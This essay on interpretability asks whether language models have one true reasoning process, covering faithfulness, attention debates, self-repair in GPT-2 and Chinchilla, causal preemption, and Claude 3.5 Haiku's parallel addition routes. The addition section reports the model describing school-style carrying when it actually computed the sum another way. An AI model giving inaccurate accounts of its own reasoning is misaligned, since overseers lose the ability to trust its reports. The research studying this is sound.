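# Whether neural networks have a single true reasoning process for explanations to match

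## What "the model's true reasoning process" assumes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules the network follows. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers therefore construct explanations, such as heat maps of the words that mattered to an answer, or self-explanations, in which the model states its reasons.

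The usual standard for judging an explanation is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, adopted this definition and knew of no better one. It is still in use. *Lie to Me* (2026) asks whether a model's written reasoning represents its "actual reasoning process", and the benchmark *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a language model judge whether a text reflects the "internal reasoning process that led to the answer".

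All of these phrasings assume that a model has exactly one true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg recognized this difficulty in the same paper, where they asked "what is a reasoning process of a model" and how anyone could compare two of them, but they left both questions open.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and it is independent of faithfulness. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sensible paragraphs whatever the classifier does. Jacovi and Goldberg considered a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of how the model reached it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

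Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Their fictional example is a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map is wrong about what the model relied on.

People cannot supply the right answers for a test of faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Researchers have mostly used indirect tests instead, such as adding a hint to the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of these tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. For one small Llama 2 model on a logic task, five tests of its written reasoning gave shares of faithful cases ranging from 2% to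 67%. They concluded that the tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than its inner workings. The spread is more worrying because the definition of faithfulness does not provide an agreed quantity for the tests to estimate.

### One process, made of steps

The definition's assumptions are easiest to see in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. Each step builds on the one before. Asking whether this text matches the true reasoning process assumes that something inside the network also happens in steps that sentences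 could list.

Another assumption is that the reasoning process is unique. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on what they called the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They stated it to make it explicit, and it is false as a general claim about programs. To sum the numbers from 1 to 100, one program can add them one at a time, while another can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both output 5,050, and the two methods agree for every other upper limit too.

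### How a transformer computes an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits a prompt such as "24 ÷ 3 =" into tokens, say "24", "÷", "3" and "=". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains multiple attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network). A head at the position of "=" can use the vectors at all earlier positions, which is how information about "24" and "3" gets there. The MLP uses only the vector at its own position.

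Heads and MLPs both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and for this reason, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, the running total has the name residual stream. If x is the vector at "=" when it enters a layer, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of that layer's heads, then the layer computes

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + …

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, because a head in a later layer can pick up what an earlier head put there. After the last layer the network scores every token in its vocabulary against the final vector. Here "8" should score highest. This single run from input to output is a forward pass, and it yields one token.

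Because the components' outputs are added together, the score for "8" is also a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step). With invented figures, one head might contribute 2, another head 1 and an MLP 3, while some other component subtracts 1, for a total of 5, so no single component produced the answer. The MLP's 3 depended on what the two heads had written into the stream, so part of it could just as well be credited to the heads. Heads in the same layer also have no order among themselves, because they run at the same time.

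The layers still run in order, and *The Transformer Cookbook* likens a transformer to a straight-line program in which each layer can use everything that earlier layers computed. In one sense, then, a unique process exists, because anyone with the weights can write out every multiplication and addition in the forward pass. But that record runs to billions of operations, none of which is about division. People who ask for a model's reasoning want something much shorter, in terms like "recalled that 3 × 8 is 24". The dispute is over whether a short account of that kind is also unique.

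Barez and colleagues doubt that a model has a single reasoning process. They suggest that, for 24 ÷ 3, different attention heads may simultaneously recognise a memorised fact, place the numbers in the multiplication table for 8, and compute the division. They infer that a sequential narrative can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways. That doesn't follow, because a text can report that two things happened at once even though it has to mention them one after the other. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Parallel computation is still a problem for explanations that present one route as the only one.

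### Features that share space

A second obstacle is how the vectors store information. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, although early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore works with features. A feature is a structure in the space of possible vectors, often a direction, whose activity both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour with respect to it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by using overlapping directions.

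For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a circle 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in two dimensions. If only the first feature is active, the vector is the first arrow. Measuring the vector along each arrow gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, so a rule that ignores negative readings correctly identifies the active feature. If the first two are active, the vector is the sum of their arrows. The readings are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same rule still works. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme can therefore represent more features than there are dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

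The drawback is that a vector no longer has a single reading. Since the three arrows sum to zero, "features one and two at strength 1" gives exactly the same vector as "features one and two at strength 2, and feature three at strength 1". An analyst will prefer the shorter description, perhaps with good reason, but both descriptions fit the vector. The same caution applies to real models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that it is not necessarily the only or the complete representation of refusal.

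### Testing by intervention

Researchers find out what a component does by changing it and watching the output. In an ablation, they remove its contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model no longer answers "8", the component mattered. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the component didn't matter, because later components sometimes make up for the loss (self-repair).

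An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more specific. The researcher runs the model on "24 ÷ 4 =", saves the output of one head, and inserts it into a run on "24 ÷ 3 =". If the answer changes from 8 to 6, the head carries something that depends on the divisor. The result depends on which input the saved output comes from. If the researcher had patched from "32 ÷ 4 =", whose answer is also 8, a head that carries only the quotient would have shown no effect.

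With enough of these interventions, researchers can propose a circuit, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. They then often measure how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the whole network's output. The literature calls this "faithfulness" too, but this report calls it "circuit faithfulness" because a circuit can score well on it while other parts of the network do the same job by a different route.

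### The attention debate

The field first argued about uniqueness in 2019, over recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. These older models process text word by word, and the attention layer gives each word a weight. By then, people commonly displayed the weights as a heat map and presented the highlighted words as the reason for the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took a negative film review that such a model had scored at 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. The original attention weights fell heavily on the word "waste", which looks like a good reason for the score. They then searched for different weights, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and found a set that concentrated on words such as "was" and still gave 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible. They found such alternatives in most of their datasets,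 but when a model had detected diabetes in a patient's records, moving the weights usually changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the model had never produced the substitute attention weights. They argued that a fair rival would be a complete model trained to give the same predictions with different attention. They trained such models and found rivals, though with less extreme weights. One rival classified a set of film reviews as well as the original did, but the rivals' weights carried less information about the text. When they used these weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, it scored 0.70 on the film reviews, compared with 0.91 using the original weights and 0.86 using no weighting.

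Wiegreffe and Pinter's deeper objection was that an explanation need not be the only one. Attention, they wrote, provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and the existence of another does not make the first false. Jain and Wallace had allowed that several plausible explanations might exist, but wanted the model to highlight all of them if so. Neither side, however, had shown two correct accounts of the same run of one network. The substituted attention weights did not come from a real run, and the retrained models were different networks, each of which might have had a single true account of its own.

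*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a simple model for which two correct explanations disagree about whether a word mattered. The model scores a review 0.9 if the text contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. It therefore gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7. One explanation attributes the score to "nice" alone, because that word triggered the rule and would have been enough by itself. The other uses Shapley values, which average how much each word adds to the score over every order in which the words could be added. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes before "good" and 0.1 if it comes after, so its value is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes before "nice" and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.3.

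### Three questions in one phrase

Camburu's model has no hidden workings, so its two explanations cannot be rival guesses about an unknown process. They are answers to different requests. The phrase "the true reasoning process" runs together three questions that need separate treatment:

- Does one process exist, at any level above the raw arithmetic?
- If it does, could any test tell it apart from rivals that produce the same results?
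- Which of the true descriptions of a network should an explanation in words have to match?

For Camburu's rules, only the last question is open. The retrained attention models raise the question about tests, because their outputs alone would not show which network produced them. A transformer that may both recall the answer to 24 ÷ 3 and calculate it in the same forward pass raises the question of whether a single true reasoning process exists.

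Building a model out of known steps does not settle all three assumptions. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text from those words only, so the steps are certain by design. Yet on a four-way news task, where guessing would score 25%, a separate classifier that saw only the positions of the selected words recovered the label 35% to 42% of the time. The first component could therefore be choosing the label itself and encoding it in its selection. The experiment did not show that the second component used this code, only that nothing ruled it out. The description "It selected these words and then classified them" would be true either way, but it would mislead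 almost everyone who read it if the second component was relying on the code.

Jacovi and Goldberg, in the paper that gave the standard definition, proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. That is sensible for approximations, which always lose something, but even a partial match requires something to match. Barez and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful if it describes "a correct causal abstraction" of the computation, roughly a simpler algorithm that responds to interventions as the network does. Because they write "a" where the older definition has "the", their definition allows more than one correct abstraction.

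## Backup components and self-repair

Researchers first saw a language model make up for lost parts in a task called indirect object identification. The model has to continue a sentence like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right word is "Mary", which can be found by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. They measured its performance in logits, which are a network's scores for tokens. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name. Later papers call this difference the margin.

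### The circuit that finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing the outputs of individual heads with those from sentences about three unrelated people and looking for replacements that changed the margin. They found a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. Two negative name mover heads also attend to names but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

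The researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now raising the logit of "Mary", and the researchers named the eight strongest of them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured "John".

The faithfulness measure could not show whether the backup and negative heads belonged in the circuit. The full circuit reproduced 87% of the model's margin, but a smaller circuit without those heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two still matched. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose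 removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart.

### What an ablation measures

A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit while every other component keeps its original value. An ordinary ablation measures the head's total effect, which also includes how later components change in response. If later components merely used the head's output, ablating it should lower the logit by at least the direct effect, because those components would lose their input too. Often the logit falls by less, and the difference is called self-repair.

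Suppose that a head adds 3 logits to "Mary", and that later components supply 2.4 when a researcher removes it. The logit falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the formula

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

which here gives −0.6 − (−3) = 2.4. Anyone who saw only the result of the ablation would put the head's importance at a fifth of what it actually wrote.

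Two different arrangements can produce these numbers. In one, a backup head contributes nothing while the first head works and adds 2.4 logits when the first head is ablated. In the other, a later component subtracts 2.4 logits in response to the first head's output, and stops when that output is removed. The ablation effect is 0.6 logits either way, but in the normal run all 3 of the first head's logits reach the output if there is a backup, and only 0.6 do if there is an opposing component. Explaining how the model reached its answer requires knowing which arrangement it has, and the ablation alone is not enough to tell.

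### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both arrangements in a larger model, Google DeepMind's seven-billion-weight Chinchilla 7B. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, as layer 20 did in one example after they ablated layer 18. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

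Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop spare capacity. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

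### Repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads while models from several families processed ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia models. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, a model could correct almost none of the loss on one token and overcorrect on another.

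Some of this repair does not come from other heads or MLPs at all. Just before scoring the tokens, the network divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. If an ablated head was pointing the same way as the rest of the vector, its removal makes the vector shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. Writing S and S′ for the divisor before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derived, for a head with no other components after it,

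change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 (invented figures), the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no component has taken over the head's function. In the paper's measurements, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure presented as a rough indication.

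They traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that partly erase what an earlier head wrote. When the head is removed, these neurons erase less, an effect the paper calls anti-erasure. A few such neurons often did much of the repair on a given prompt, but different prompts involved different neurons. Here individual neurons, rather than whole layers, oppose an earlier component.

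The backup name movers look more like true backups, although Rushing and Nanda observed that they also move names on general text, so backing up the name movers is not their only role. When the researchers gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, they began moving names in the original task too, possibly because both groups respond to the same signal in the stream and the name movers normally remove it before the backups can respond. Other kinds of heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to have such backups.

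### Finding a backup before it acts

A backup that contributes nothing in the undamaged model is hard to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical to any method that measures components one at a time in the intact model, because removing either changes nothing. The difference appears only when the components the backup stands in for are missing.

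Their method therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of primary heads. It ranks the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the primary heads are gone. They tested it on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary set. The method scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model, on a scale where 1 means all eight known backups rank above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The score was about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was not just picking out heads that react to any damage.

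In the same experiments, removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits. The backups' response had therefore helped preserve the margin. Since the backups were already adding 0.57 logits between them in the intact model, they are better described as minor contributors that become major ones than as dormant heads.

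It is less clear how far the method works beyond this circuit. An analyst has to supply the primary set. In 12 tests across four kinds of circuit, the method's ranking agreed only weakly with separately measured repair. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged 0.12.

### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mostly an artefact of ablation. They propose that later components always respond to the strength of an earlier signal, and that ablation only reveals this response by changing the strength abruptly. They tested the idea by reducing the signal in steps.

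Their main task asked four models of seven to nine billion weights whether a statement was true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between the one they had on the original statement (a dose of 1) and the one they had on a matching statement with the opposite truth value (a dose of −1). At each dose λ they measured the contribution E of a later component, and they fitted the line

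E = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight. A component that switched on only after the signal had failed would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 instead had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted most of the variation at intermediate doses that the researchers had held back.

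The evidence for a smooth response is stronger than the evidence for a straight line. According to the paper's appendix, joining neighbouring measurements predicted responses at the held-back doses more accurately than the single line did. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statements, so the average could rise gradually even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement.

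On the indirect object task, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted two of GPT-2 small's name movers and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest, for a backup head, was −0.13. Much of the apparent repair in this famous example may come from one head that stops suppressing "Mary".

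That does not make the backup heads suppressors as well. A negative slope only means that a head contributes more when the name movers contribute less. This can also be true of a head that helped from the start, as the backups did in the measurements by Gong and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the connection exists before any ablation, but they overgeneralize when they treat every case of it as the release of opposition.

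### Separate accounts for each kind of repair

The clearest accounting so far comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who measured the different kinds of repair side by side. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and H is the harm that reached the output. The other terms make up the repair. R comes from heads that suppress the answer less than before, B from the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N from the final rescaling. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair totaled 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling.

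How much of the damage a model repairs changes with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution in six Pythia models. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation removed. The largest, with 12 billion, had a net loss of about 0.38 logits. One reason is that suppressing heads normally lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had far more suppression to release.

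The large model still had backups, however. In a separate test on it, an ablation that removed 0.85 logits caused only 0.58 logits of harm. The harm rose to 0.88 when the researchers froze the responding heads at their original outputs. Yet the attention heads' net response was only 0.07 logits, perhaps because many small changes partly cancelled out. These models are small by current standards, and all the prompts came from one family of templates, so the trend may not extend to other tasks or to the largest models.

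Self-repair also occurs when components are degraded but not deleted. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-weight model at low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads remained active, and their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. A model can thus give nearly the same answers while producing them in a considerably different way.

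### Was the removed part a cause?

A head may have been part of a model's reasoning even if the answer stays the same when a researcher removes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes from David Lewis a standard philosophical example of a cause whose removal would not have changed the outcome. Two assassins aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. If A had not fired, B would have, and the dictator would still have died. Even so, A's shot caused the death. This is preemption, where either of two routes would have been enough but one kept the other from operating.

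Lewis's answer was to follow the chain of events. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) sets out a newer test, due to Joseph Halpern, which holds some of the other facts as they actually were and then checks whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If we hold fixed that B did not fire and remove A's shot, the dictator lives, so A's shot counts as a cause, while B's aim doesn't count as one whichever facts we hold fixed.

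Freezing the backups and removing the name movers applies much the same test to a network. Measuring the direct effect takes this to the extreme by holding every other component at its actual value. By this standard, a head that contributed 3 logits was part of how the model reached its answer, even if backups would have replaced all 3 after its removal. A completely inactive backup was not part of it, although it would matter if someone damaged the model.

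*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classed both backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. It adds that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup. That is true only when repair is incomplete, because if the backup compensates fully, ablating either component alone leaves the output unchanged.

Preemption is therefore compatible with a single true process. An account naming the primary heads and one naming the backups may predict the same answer, but only one of them describes what happened in that forward pass. However, even the correct account does not imply that the model would have answered differently without the heads it names. This inference is common, and a user who relies on it may be badly wrong.

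Applying Halpern's test to networks raises two difficulties. First, Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a network into internal states that no input would produce, and freezing a backup head while removing a name mover creates such a state. This matters little for heads that write straight to the output, because their direct effect can be calculated from the undamaged run. It matters more for the heads that detect the repeated "John", which act only through other heads. Second, freezing everything else would hide these heads' influence completely, so the researcher has to choose what to freeze. Halpern's test requires only that some choice reveal a dependence, and in a network with thousands of components that standard may be too easy to meet.

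The other difficulty is that real backups are rarely dormant. The backups in GPT-2 small were already contributing before the ablation, so an account that names only the three name movers is incomplete rather than one of two equally good accounts.

### When both routes are active

Overdetermination is the harder case. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses the example of several arsonists who each drop a match when one match would be enough to start the fire. The fire would have started even if any one of them had not dropped a match, yet the paper counts each as an actual cause. Freezing does not single one out, since every match was burning. Lewis thought such cases have no clear answer and so should not be used to judge a theory. The border between overdetermination and preemption is also disputed, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal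 Theories of Causality* (2017) describes an anomaly in how the theory of Halpern and Judea Pearl separates the two.

In a network, the equivalent would be two components that each push a later one close to its maximum, so removing either would barely change the result. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which inserting any one component's signal is enough to change the output, but removing any one component is not. An analyst would credit every component using the first test and none using the second. Mueller recommends using both tests, and ablating components in groups as well as individually.

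As of 2024, according to Mueller, nobody had shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. Components' contributions usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference to the logit. But if the question is why the model answered "Mary", all that matters is that "Mary" had a higher logit than the alternative. Suppose the two would be tied without three heads that each add 1 logit to "Mary". Removing any one or two of these heads would shrink the margin but leave the answer unchanged. All three are active, so the facts about which heads acted don't single one out as the reason for the answer. The same would be true of two complete methods of reaching an answer if both ran in the same forward pass and either was enough.

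## Parallel routes to the same answer

A network can also combine parallel routes when neither is enough on its own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the sum while another determines its last digit, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, as taught in school.

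### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a companion paper from the same team at Anthropic, identified the features active at the "=" token, where the model has to produce its answer. To find what each feature responds to, the team ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when the feature was active.

The route to the last digit starts with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activate a feature for the combination, which the researchers call a lookup-table feature because the model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits. The lookup-table feature then activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

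The route that estimates the sum's size works the same way but is less precise. Features for the rough size of each number activate a lookup-table feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Neither this estimate nor the last digit is enough to determine the sum, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model will still be right if the estimate is off by up to 4. A third route, of medium precision, also contributes.

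The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs passes a threshold. Let p(a) be the input it gets from the first number and q(b) the input from the second, both measured so that the threshold is zero. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too, which means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the network has to compute something in between.

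Ameisen and colleagues then changed the features in the real model. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit route collapsed, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit one would expect from adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size route but did not affect the last digit.

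The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside sums written with a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of academic citations, where the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

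In its own explanation, the model instead described the school method, writing that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that the same features were active when the model answered 95 in that conversation, so it had not switched to the school method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. Barez and colleagues class the self-explanation as "lossy, not false", but whether that is right depends on the level of description at which one reads "carried the 1".

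In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, whereas in the researchers' account the size estimate does not depend on the last digit. The answer of 98 is consistent with both accounts, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and used the school method would also get 98. The better evidence is that the size features stayed active while the last-digit route was suppressed.

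### What an attribution graph shows

Both papers rely on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. To find features, the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs. The features are the transcoder's units. There are far more of them than there are neurons in the MLPs, but training penalises the transcoder for using many at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs swapped for the transcoder.

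For a given prompt, the researchers fix two things at their values in the original run: how much each attention head attends to each token, and the divisors used in rescaling. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. With all this in place, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product,

contribution = activity of the source × weight of the connection

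and a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. If "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and its connection to the lookup-table feature has a weight of 0.5 (invented figures), it contributes 1. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand, and a label such as "the sum is near 92" usually covers several.

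The corrected replacement model matches the original's output exactly, but only because error terms make up the difference. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time on a test that left out the easiest tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so anything that passes through one can't be traced. In a graph for a request with scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost everything on the scrambled words.

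Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option. That step depended on where the attention heads attended, which the method takes as given.

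Interventions on the real model are a weaker check for such errors than they seem. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. When they compared the replacement model with the original more broadly, a change had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably after many layers.

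Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their claim that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" rests on published cases from that quarter. The unexplained part of the computation could contain more routes, but a transcoder can also split one mechanism into several features. For example, no single feature for saying "during" was active in all twelve prompts that the model completed with that word. The existence of parallel routes in the addition case is well supported, but any count of them depends partly on the tool. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

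### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The addition routes supply different parts of the answer, so *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats them as complementary parts of one "coalitional computation". A model answering a question about state capitals comes closer to using two complete methods.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, perhaps learned from similar sentences in its training data. The attribution graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. Other connections run directly from the Dallas features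 to the Austin ones.

Interventions confirmed the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of some other state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

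If the model had simply recalled "Austin" on seeing "Dallas", this swap should have made no difference, because "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The direct association was therefore too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer. But the swap does not measure how much the association contributed in the ordinary run, because the researchers strengthened the other state's features as well as suppressing those for Texas. It also does not show that the association could have produced "Austin" by itself, so overdetermination has not yet been demonstrated here.

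The model therefore both reasoned its way to Austin and remembered it, in unknown proportions. An explanation that mentions only the two reasoning steps describes a route that the model used and that strongly affects its answer, but it leaves out the remembered association. That omission could matter on another prompt where the association points to the wrong city.

### Heuristics or a clock

Researchers outside Anthropic have studied how open-weight models do addition and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a bag of heuristics, meaning many simple rules that each favour certain answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models use an algorithm called the Clock. Both studies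 included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

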